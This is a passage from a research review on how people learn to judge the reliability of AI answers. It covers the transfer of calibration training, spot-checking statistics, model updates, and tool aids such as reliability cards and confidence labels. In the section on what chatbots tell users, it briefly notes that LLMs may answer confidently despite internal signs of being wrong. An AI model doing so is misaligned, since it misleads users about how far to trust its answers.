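Fan and colleagues included requests that people might have good reason to accept, and their results look more like general resistance than discernment. Players of the LLM game complied less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. However, they rated the hotel adviser as more truthful than viewers did, even though they followed its recommendations less often. Among people who agreed to pay, players also gave more than viewers to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the AI that just wanted money ($43 against $61). Fan and colleagues take these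 differences as signs of discernment. The payments are weak evidence because the money was imaginary and only about a third of the viewers asked by the AI that wanted money paid anything, probably around 15 people.

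## Does the skill carry over to new tasks, new models and everyday work?

Calibration training carries over to some new tasks, but its effect is usually weaker there. Nearly all the evidence comes from people judging their own answers. Hardly any studies have tested whether people who learn to judge one AI can then judge another. In everyday work, too few answers get checked for people to learn to judge an AI without training.

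Several things can change after training, and researchers have studied some much more than others. Below, "no study" means that none of the studies discussed so far looked at the question.

| What changes after training | Judging one's own answers | Judging an AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| The questions, on the same subject | Many studies; training usually helps | Several studies; results depend on the task |
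| The subject | A few studies; mixed results | One school workshop; mixed results |
| The AI model | Does not apply | No study |
| The length of the task | No study | No study |
| Feedback stops | Several studies; some of the gain remains | City photos; little gain |
| Months pass | A few studies; some of the gain remains | No study |

### From general knowledge to petroleum engineering

Writing a separate calibration course for each of an oil company's many kinds of specialist would be laborious. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether one course based on general knowledge could serve them all. They studied 54 current and recent students at an Australian school of petroleum engineering.

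The students answered each question with a range that they were 80% sure contained the right number. They first answered 30 general knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. Then 25 of them received a document with their own calibration curve, a plot of their ranges against the right answers, and advice on giving wider ranges. Everyone then answered 20 more general knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer sandstone is than coal.

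| Ranges that contained the right answer (target: 80%) | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, before training | 42% | about half |
| General knowledge, after training | 59% | about half |
| Petroleum engineering | 50% | about half |

The trained and untrained groups did equally well on petroleum engineering, which suggests that nothing carried over. But the trained group did significantly better on it than on their first quiz, which suggests that about half the improvement carried over. Part of that rise may be luck, because they had started slightly below the untrained group. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete, and it is hard to say more with groups this small.

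They suspect that the students didn't recognise the engineering questions as the same kind of task. In research on analogies, people often fail to use a solution they know because a new problem looks different on the surface. That is plausible here, since the main lesson was to give wider ranges, which would have worked as well for questions about rocks as for questions about rivers. The students may also have thought the warning didn't apply to a subject they had studied for years, although they were no better calibrated about it.

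If the explanation is right, part of the remedy is easy. Babadimas and colleagues suggest telling people explicitly to apply the training to the new questions. A course for lawyers who use AI could likewise end with legal questions, so the lawyers don't have to make the connection themselves.

In an earlier experiment by Bornstein and Zickafoose, which Babadimas and colleagues describe, training with general knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories but didn't improve their calibration or discrimination. A general drop in confidence could produce this result, so reduced overconfidence on a new task isn't enough to show that the skill carried over.

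The intelligence analysts Kelly and Mandel studied also changed subjects, from a course on many topics to tests about cities. They still gave wider ranges, but they also grew more underconfident on true/false questions, which suggests that a habit of doubting themselves carried over too.

### Does it help to practise on varied tasks?

If people fail to recognise a new task because they have practised on only one kind, varied practice should help. Adams and Adams (1961) tested varied training in *Realism of confidence judgments*, an experiment Lichtenstein and colleagues summarise. On the first day, participants judged what percentage of dots were blue. On the second and fourth days they judged whether general statements were true, and on the third they lifted weights blindfolded. On the fifth day they had a new task, deciding whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated.

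Eight people received feedback on their calibration during the first four days, and eight others received none. On the fifth day, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was significantly smaller in the group that had received feedback. Nobody had practised on the word pairs used that day, so this is fairly direct evidence of transfer. We can't tell whether variety helped, because no group spent the four days practising on a single task. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, who had less variety, showed no transfer to two of the tasks they were tested on, which suggests that variety may help.

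Good calibration across a mixture of tasks can also hide poor calibration on each of them. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe a 1960 experiment by Clarke, in which five people identified words through noise and rated their confidence. Twelve practice tests helped them calibrate, and on average they seemed well calibrated. But they were overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about clearer ones.

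The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose it is right 95% of the time about spelling and 65% of the time about tax. A user who asks about each equally often and is 80% confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated overall. If that user moves to a job where all the questions are about tax, the same 80% confidence is 15 points too high.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested whether generic training carries over to forecasts of real events. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training, which took less than half an hour, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores.

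Gruetzemacher and colleagues see this as a sign that generic training can generalise across subjects, but they call it only a proof of concept. They matched students on certain characteristics, but others, such as enthusiasm for the exercise, might explain some of the gain. Football is also a relatively easy test of transfer, because forecasters can soon look up who won.

### Does the effect last?

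The longest-running evidence comes from geopolitical forecasting tournaments run for the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* reports that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters, in four tournaments that each lasted most of a year. Each year, forecasters chose which questions to answer from a list of 100 to 150, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The training covered general principles, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, so forecasters had to work out how to apply them to each question.

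This is much closer to real work than a second quiz on the same afternoon. But the researchers revised and extended the training each year, so the results don't show that people remembered one hour of training for four years. Forecasters could also see their scores and rankings, and the analysis includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. A better Brier score alone doesn't show that calibration improved.

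Moore and colleagues measured forecasters' calibration over three years in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. Forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy and continued to as new information came in. Overconfidence was only about 3%, and training combined with teamwork reduced it to 1%. So people can stay well calibrated for a long time if they keep making forecasts and learning the outcomes. But these forecasters needed little correction to begin with, so the study is a poor guide to how long a large correction would last.

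The petroleum students are more like people who take a course and then go back to work. Before the experiment, 31 of the 54 had already taken a course that taught calibration, yet they were about as overconfident as the others. Babadimas and colleagues think these students probably lost the benefit because they hadn't kept practising. But the course may never have worked, since nobody reports how well calibrated they were when it ended.

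Some feedback produces no improvement to retain. In *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) compared two kinds of feedback and found that neither improved calibration. One kind told people after each block of questions whether they were over- or underconfident.

### What does one good answer tell you about the next?

People who use an AI also have to apply what they know about it to new tasks. If a chatbot has just explained a chemistry problem correctly, they have to decide how much more to trust it on biology or tax.

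In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to estimate how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including academic subjects, law and logic puzzles.

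For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change it. The model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer from the AI and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers deliberately collected more of the pairs that change people's minds, but the difference suggests that people learn more from an AI's failures than from its successes.

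People seem to generalise about an LLM much as they would about a person. After seeing it get a chemistry question wrong, they doubt its answers on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom doesn't change what they expect of its arithmetic. This is reasonable, but LLMs don't always have the same pattern of abilities as people. Llama-2 70B, for example, worked out an economic quantity and then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but not in an almost identical one. In both cases, seeing the right answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

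Vafa and colleagues use an invented example to show how this can make a more capable model less reliable in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second understandably conclude that it is good at mathematics. If they give it 100 questions in each of the three areas, it gets all 100 single-variable calculus questions wrong.

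Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight real LLMs. GPT-4 ranked first when relying on a wrong answer was no worse than passing up a right one, but last when users needed to be 99% sure before relying on it. They conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

That conclusion goes further than the numbers justify. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. The published scores imply that people would be about 63% confident in GPT-4 on such questions, compared with 61% for the much weaker Alpaca. These figures are also predictions of people's beliefs, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is safer to conclude that people would have been too confident in the wrong answers of all eight models, to about the same degree. The models are now old, and newer ones will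 fail on different questions, but people may still generalise in the same way.

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports similar evidence for robots. In the study, 32 people watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car each succeed or fail at two tasks, and rated their trust in each machine on three other tasks, from 1 to 7. With the household robot, their trust in another task of the same kind, such as picking up a different object, ended up 0.28 points from their trust in the task they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for a different kind of task, such as moving around a room. What they had watched still affected their trust in the different kind of task, but by less.

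The machines followed scripts, and the study didn't measure whether they could do the other tasks, so we don't know whether people's trust was justified. Different kinds of tasks are also easier to tell apart with a robot, which picks things up with its arm and gets around on its wheels, than with a chatbot, which answers questions about chemistry and tax in the same text box and tone.

### From short tasks to long ones

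Experience with short tasks is particularly likely to make people overconfident about long ones. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is usually several times shorter.

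Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If its chance of success follows the kind of curve that METR fits to its results, it falls like this:

| Time the task takes a skilled person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 23% |

Someone who gives this model five-minute tasks every day could learn to expect it to succeed 97% of the time, and be perfectly calibrated for those tasks. If they were equally confident about a five-hour task, they would be overconfident by 47 points, because the model's success rate at that length is 50%.

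They might correct for this by treating the long task as a chain of short ones. A five-hour task contains 60 five-minute steps, and 0.97 to the 60th power is only 16%, so they would be underconfident by 34 points. This calculation assumes that a single mistake ruins the task, but an AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, can notice and fix some of its mistakes. A user who knows both the 50% and the 80% horizon can make a much better estimate than one who only knows how the model does on short tasks. But METR mostly tests software tasks, and the curve may differ for other work.

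People also get less practice at judging long tasks. Someone might see the results of 50 short tasks in a week but only one or two long ones, which usually take longer to check. A course that uses only short questions would give people no practice on long tasks, where they are most likely to be overconfident.

### Why everyday work teaches people so little

Li and Steyvers' participants learned quickly with constant feedback, but at work people usually find out the right answer only if they check or if an error causes trouble.

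Suppose a user checks n randomly chosen answers and finds nothing wrong. If the AI's error rate is e, the chance of this happening is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can set this chance to 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate.

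| Checks without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the rule gives 30%, because it is less exact for small n) |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

An AI that is wrong 6% of the time would pass 50 checks without an error about one time in twenty, so a clean result isn't solid proof of reliability. If the user finds one error among the 50, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 9%. Checking 300 answers at five minutes each takes 25 hours, or about seven months at two answers every working day.

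The rule also assumes that the user notices every error. If the user catches only half of them, the upper bound doubles, so the error rate could still be as high as about 12% after 50 checks that find no errors.

Few people choose answers to check at random. Many check the ones that look strange, which is often a sensible use of their time but teaches them little about the answers that look fine. User B from the earlier example checked only the 40 doubtful answers, and so would never find out if the 60 answers at 95% confidence were right only 85% of the time.

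B could fix this by also checking a random tenth of the confident answers. That adds six checks, or half an hour, for every 100 answers. After 1,000 answers, B would have 60 random checks and should expect to find three errors if the confident answers really are 95% accurate, or nine if they are 85% accurate. The errors caught will rarely justify the time spent, so it makes sense to treat the extra checks as a way to stay calibrated.

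Keeping a written record can also reveal mistakes that people wouldn't otherwise notice. *Takeaways from calibration training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's practice on about 500 quiz questions and everyday predictions. Their calibration felt worse whenever the type of question changed, and it took some practice and feedback to recover. Their record showed that only three of the ten events they had given a two-thirds chance had happened. They realised that they tended to say "two-thirds" whenever they had no good way to estimate.

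This is one person's experience with only ten predictions, and someone who searches a record for confidence levels that look wrong will sometimes find one by chance. But the writer could then watch for the habit in later predictions, which would have been difficult without the record.

### What happens when the model changes?

A developer can replace the model within seven months, and checks on the old version are then much weaker evidence about the new one. Errors may become rarer overall but more common on the questions a particular user asks. Someone who knew that the old version was wrong 10% of the time would need 29 random checks in a row without an error to reject, by the same 5% standard, the hypothesis that the new one is wrong just as often.

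Out-of-date beliefs about an AI's accuracy can waste time whether the AI has improved or got worse. Suppose checking an answer takes 5 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 30. A user who thinks the AI is right 80% of the time checks all 100 answers, which takes 500 minutes. If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 95%, leaving the answers unchecked would waste only 150 minutes, so a user who doesn't notice the improvement loses 350 minutes on every 100 answers. Now suppose an error wastes 90 minutes, and a user who has learned that the AI is right 95% of the time has stopped checking. If its accuracy falls to 80%, that user loses 1,800 minutes on every 100 answers to errors that 500 minutes of checking would have caught.

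The experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues comes closest to testing such a change. Five confident mistakes led people to bet less long after the AI had become reliable again. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, cites evidence that first impressions of an AI can continue to shape people's judgements regardless of its real accuracy. It describes the work on how such biases affect trust in AI as unfinished.

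A model update can make the accuracy figures and lists of weak spots taught in a course out of date, but it doesn't change what people know about their own limits or the subject knowledge that helps them spot errors. Habits such as checking some answers at random, recording the results, and starting a new record after an update should also remain useful. The analysts' course encouraged a similar habit by telling trainees to track and score their real-world estimates, but Kelly and Mandel's study ended too soon to show whether they did.

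Users can also prepare for updates by keeping a private set of questions from their own work, with answers they have verified, and giving the same questions to each new version. Suppose the old and new versions differ on nine of 40 questions, and the new one is right on eight of those nine. If the two were equally good, the new one would do this well only about 2% of the time. A small set can therefore show that a model has improved, even though getting all 40 questions right would still be consistent with an error rate of about 7%. It can't show much about kinds of work it leaves out, and long tasks are especially hard to include because each one takes so long to mark.

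Researchers could test these habits fairly easily by training people on one AI, replacing it with another that makes different mistakes, and counting how many answers people need before their confidence matches the new AI's accuracy. One group would learn only the first AI's accuracy and weak spots, while another would learn to check answers and keep records. Telling only half of each group about the replacement would show whether people notice on their own that they need the habits or can apply them only after being told of the change.

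## Do changes to the AI tool work better than training its user?

Several changes to AI tools have reduced people's overconfidence or improved their decisions while they used the changed tool. There is little evidence that such changes work better than training, because most experiments compare a changed tool with an ordinary one and don't vary the training. There is even less evidence that people judge AI outputs better once they go back to an ordinary tool.

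A tool has some advantages over a course. It can display guidance about the answer the user is reading, so the user doesn't have to remember a lesson from months ago. A developer can also update the tool along with the model, whereas users may need dozens of checks to notice that a new version is more or less accurate.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is the onboarding experiment by Mozannar, Lee and colleagues. Neither training nor built-in recommendations about when to trust ChatGPT clearly helped people answer multiple-choice questions. So putting advice in the tool instead of a course doesn't necessarily make it useful.

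### A reliability card for each task

In *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, Welsch (2026) compared four changes to an LLM assistant in an experiment where 917 people worked on planning and organising problems. One group saw a reliability card for each task, another got contrasting replies, a third used an assistant with built-in pause points, and a fourth reflected after each problem. Everyone else used the ordinary assistant.

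The cards and the contrasting replies made people's estimates more accurate and reduced their overconfidence. Welsch reports no such benefit from pauses or reflection. Perhaps the cards and contrasting replies helped because they give users new information, while a pause only gives them time to think. But a prompt to reflect did help the students in Ren's study reject wrong advice, so the value of reflection may depend on the task.

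The cards and contrasting replies also improved discrimination across all problems combined, but Welsch could not establish that they improved it on average within individual problems. Suppose people using an assistant do equal numbers of scheduling and budgeting problems, and solve 80% of the scheduling problems and 40% of the budgeting ones. Without a card, they are 60% confident in every answer, so their AUC is 0.5. A card shows them how the assistant does on each kind of problem, and they become 80% confident in schedules and 40% confident in budgets. Their overall AUC rises to 0.71. But their AUC among budgets alone is still 0.5, because they are 40% confident in every budget, right or wrong. They now know that budgets need more checking, which is useful, but they still can't tell which budgets contain mistakes.

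Welsch did not establish that any of the four changes improved people's solutions. This is less surprising given that someone who learns an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, when people rejected an LLM's answer, their own answer was usually wrong too. The cards might help more where people can look up the answer or skip the question.

### A second opinion from three other models

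The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues did make better decisions. Seventy-two doctors worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also got a nudge with two parts:

- A benchmark-accuracy cue told doctors how well ChatGPT does on a standard test, to give them a realistic starting expectation.
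- A traffic light and a numerical rating told them how accurate the recommendation for the current case was likely to be. The rating was an average from three LLMs of different families. If the three gave 90%, 70% and 20%, for example, the doctor would see 60%.

Doctors who got the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, the nudge raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered average scores by 14 points, so the nudge may have reversed about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

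All 72 doctors had already received AI training, so the trial shows that a nudge can add to training, but not how untrained doctors would do with the nudge alone.

The trial also can't show how much each part of the nudge contributed, because the same doctors got both. The traffic light probably accounted for most of the effect. The benchmark figure was the same whether a recommendation was right or wrong, and it presumably described a much more reliable AI than the one in the trial, which was wrong in half the cases.

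The traffic light may work less well in a hospital. The researchers planted the errors, so the other three models had not made them and had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, the case may be misleading, and other models may make the same mistake, so the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong answer.

If three models could reliably detect a bad recommendation, the tool could withhold or correct it before the doctor saw it. A traffic light makes most sense when the ratings are informative but not good enough to act on automatically, so doctors still need to judge when to overrule it.

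### Overall accuracy or a record on similar cases?

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an AI's performance in a study with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy, which the paper calls the most common approach in practice, did not improve people's decisions. Showing how the AI had performed on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

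The example of Users A and B shows why this could happen. Anyone who believes the overall figure ends up like User A, who can't tell which answers to check. A record for each kind of question could let people tell, as User B does, without any training.

Measuring an AI's accuracy on similar cases requires many past cases with known answers. An AI that got 17 out of 20 similar cases right could easily have a true accuracy between 62% and 97%. A broader definition of "similar" brings in more cases but makes the record less relevant to the current case.

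A model update makes both this record and users' knowledge of the AI out of date. But a developer who has kept the old cases can run them through the new version and rebuild the record before anyone uses that version. This may be the strongest argument for changing the tool, since people can't relearn an AI's weak spots that quickly.

Participants who made better decisions didn't report understanding the system better. Gurney and colleagues take this as a sign that calibration develops through exposure, not explanation. It could also mean that people learned nothing and just followed the displayed record. Only a test without the display could tell which is right.

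### When the confidence label is wrong

Displays like these can do harm if they are misleading. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI got half the puzzles right, compared with about 26% for people in a pilot study.

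On eight puzzles, the label matched the AI's answer, showing high confidence when it was right or low confidence when it was wrong, and the AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven others the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Low confidence made people reject the AI's right answers, and high confidence made them more likely to abandon their own right answers.

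Fregosi and colleagues call the two kinds of label calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of many answers taken together. They varied something closer to discrimination, which is whether the label on a single puzzle helps to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Every participant saw both kinds of label. Eight of the high and low labels pointed the right way and seven pointed the wrong way, so they were barely more informative than a coin toss, yet people followed them. They may have formed a good first impression, because the first three puzzles had no wrong answers or misleading labels. No group saw the same advice without labels, so we can't tell whether the labels did more good than harm.

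People also rated confident advice as more useful (2.48 on a four-point scale) than advice with low confidence (1.87). Users may therefore like a chatbot less if its developer makes it admit doubt more often, even if they make better decisions with it.

### Explanations or probabilities?

A tool can give reasons for its answers instead of a confidence figure. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. In one experiment, 100 people each tried to find the missing piece in ten visual patterns. Most had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten.

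People who saw the probability the AI gave to each option replaced its wrong answers with right ones 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for people who read an LLM's explanation. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four wrong answers, so the groups corrected 30 and 13 errors out of 80.

The gap looks large, but the overall difference between the four groups with AI help was not statistically significant (p = .055). The comparison is also flawed because the explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came with answers from a different model, DCNet. The two groups may therefore have seen different mistakes, some easier to spot than others.

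The researchers have become more cautious. According to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), they first called the paper *The Persuasion Paradox* and argued that fluent explanations systematically increase people's reliance on AI. Their August 2026 revision dropped that title and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

A smaller experiment with 27 people gives some support to the original worry. Seeing the AI's answer to a visual puzzle raised their accuracy from 37% to 50% but left their confidence unchanged. Seeing an explanation afterwards, in words or as a heatmap of the image, raised their confidence slightly without improving their accuracy.

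But explanations did best when 80 people answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose questions so that it was right on six out of ten:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
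| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the LLM | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group given the LLM's explanations scored above the 60% they would have got by copying the AI. They accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so they did not simply trust it more.

SmarterArticles suggests that readers can check an explanation of an LSAT question against the passage, while checking a description of a visual pattern is hard work. This would also help explain why people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues learned so little from explanations, since many exam questions depend on facts the reader doesn't know. But those experiments used much older models, and Cohen and colleagues changed both the model and the style of explanation between tasks.

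### Making answers cheaper to check

People may ignore an AI's explanations because using them takes effort. SmarterArticles describes a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefits, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check.

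In the checking rule from the start, that means lowering c, the cost of a check. If a better tool cut it from five minutes to one, and a missed error still wasted 30, the four users in that example would lose this much time in total on their 100 answers:

| User | 5 minutes per check | 1 minute per check |
|---|---|---|
| A (calibrated, can't tell answers apart) | 500 minutes | 100 minutes |
| B (calibrated, can tell answers apart) | 290 minutes | 100 minutes |
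| C (overconfident, can't tell answers apart) | 600 minutes | 100 minutes |
| D (overconfident, can tell answers apart) | 600 minutes | 130 minutes |

C is still 95% confident in every answer but expects to lose 1.5 minutes on each one left unchecked, so a one-minute check is now worthwhile and C checks all 100. Shorter checks save C far more time than learning the AI's true accuracy would, since that would only put C in A's position, at 500 minutes.

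This assumes that a quick check catches every error. If it caught only half, C would expect a one-minute check to save only 0.75 minutes, and would go back to checking nothing. Even the people who read ChatGPT's explanations of LSAT questions failed to correct more than half of its errors. A tool that makes checking quicker reduces the need for calibration only if it also makes checking reliable.

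### Catching errors at the cost of good advice

People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of interventions for people who use LLMs, points out that distrust of technology can make people ignore helpful recommendations.

The visual puzzles show how this can happen. People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors than people who read explanations, but they also accepted fewer of its right answers (75.8% against 84.2%, again not a significant difference). The AI was right 60% of the time, and the probability group scored higher overall, at 60.5% against about 57%. If each group kept correcting errors and accepting right answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the explanation group would score 77% and the probability group 72%. The probability group's advantage would disappear once the AI was right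 more than about 72% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues, Fregosi and colleagues, and Qazi and colleagues all tested people with an AI that was wrong in 40% to 50% of cases. Such a high error rate favours anything that makes users more cautious. People might well behave differently with a better AI, and the same caution could lead them to reject many correct answers from an AI that is usually right.

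### What should a chatbot tell its users?

In its design guidelines, Microsoft tells developers to help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes. The familiar warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't do this, because it gives no idea of how many. A developer could follow the guideline by giving one overall figure, but that kind of information did not help people in the study by Gurney and colleagues. Users would probably gain more from learning where the mistakes tend to be.

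A chatbot could also express more doubt in its answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* notes that LLMs often don't express uncertainty, possibly because they fail to detect that their information is wrong, or because they have some sign of this and still answer confidently.

The second problem should be easier to fix. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could, so a developer could make a model's wording reflect that confidence. This would not help when the model is wrong but its internal confidence is high. Users who rely on phrases such as "I'm not sure" might be less likely to catch those errors, because they would trust confident answers more than before.

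### What remains when the aid is gone?

If an aid improves people's judgement, taking it away and testing them again shows whether they have learned a lasting skill or still need the aid. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* did this with 300 people who had no medical training.

In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), participants looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after each of the first 100 cells and an AI's prediction after each of the next 100. They then judged more cells without seeing either.

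The AI was correct about 94% of the time, and participants knew this. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too close to 50% given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for most cells. A third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their ECE falling by about 0.05. The published estimates imply that when this group gave a cell a 95% chance of being a blast, the cell was a blast a little over 70% of the time before they saw the AI's predictions and about 83% of the time afterwards.

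Their discrimination did not clearly improve more than the other groups' did, and all three groups became slightly more accurate. The researchers conclude that people picked up a general level of certainty from the AI but did not learn which cells they should be more certain about. Performance feedback produced much the same result in the older quiz experiments, and this effect could presumably do the same harm to people who are already too cautious.

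The experiment also measured people's confidence in their own judgements of cells, not in the AI's answers. People learned most about their own limits from the display with cautious probabilities, but that display was also the most misleading about how reliable each prediction was. Anyone who took its probabilities at face value would have underestimated the AI.

The AI tool that best teaches people how far to trust it may be poor at helping them make decisions. The paper cites research by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI when it expressed more extreme confidence. A designer may therefore have to choose between improving users' decisions now and improving their judgement for later. The white blood cell experiment can't show how long any improvement in judgement lasts, because it tested people in the same session.

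Feedback on how people use an AI has not yet clearly improved their calibration. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who got such feedback underestimated their final test scores by 0.60 questions on average, and their average AUC was 0.75. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure.

Using an AI can also make people overestimate what they can do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) followed people who solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked. People who find the puzzles hard may be more likely to ask, so this doesn't show that the help made them worse. But those who asked solved 0.22 more items a minute with the AI than they later did without it, so people who judge their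 ability by what they achieve with an AI will tend to be overconfident.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found that, among 97 people, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Access to the AI did not reliably improve their later unaided performance.

### Could an assistant teach its user?

An assistant that aimed to teach would have to let users practise judging, not just give them the verdict. In *The Metacognition Paradox*, Forshaw (2026) proposes that an AI tool should ask for the user's own view before it generates anything, so that the user has something independent to compare the output with. Forshaw gives no data for this proposal, and the evidence from other studies is mixed. Ren's students, who answered first, accepted less wrong advice than the people who worked on Shaw and Nave's puzzles.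 But people in Yaniv's studies stuck to their own estimates and ended up less accurate than people who had not made any.

The assistant may teach users better by asking how likely they think its answer is to be right. It could ask this after showing the answer and before revealing its own confidence. Users would then practise the judgement they need to learn and immediately see how their estimate compares with the assistant's.

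The assistant would also have to express uncertainty consistently. Li and Steyvers' participants learned how far to trust an AI's stated confidence within 50 trials because the same figure kept the same meaning. Users can't learn this from a chatbot that says "probably" both about answers it gets right 60% of the time and about those it gets right 95% of the time.

A third possibility is for the assistant to record how confident the user was and how the answers turned out. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023) cites research in which feedback on people's self-judgements improved their ability to tell good judgements from bad ones, a more hopeful result than those of most of the older quiz experiments.

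The assistant seldom gets feedback on how its answers turned out. It could ask the user to check one randomly chosen answer each working day. But *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that it often takes 100 or more judgements to estimate how miscalibrated a person is. At one a day, 100 judgements would take nearly five months, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The record would still contain useful information about the user's general tendency to trust too much or too little.

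The assistant could then gradually withdraw its help. It might show a reliability card with every answer at first, and later with only some answers, after the user has guessed what is on the card. None of the experiments described here tested this with people's confidence in an AI's answers.

Someone who always works with the same well-designed tool may do well with its aids alone, without learning to judge AI outputs. But people also come across AI answers elsewhere, for example when a colleague pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a report. The reliability card and the traffic light don't come with it, so the reader has to decide without them whether it needs checking.
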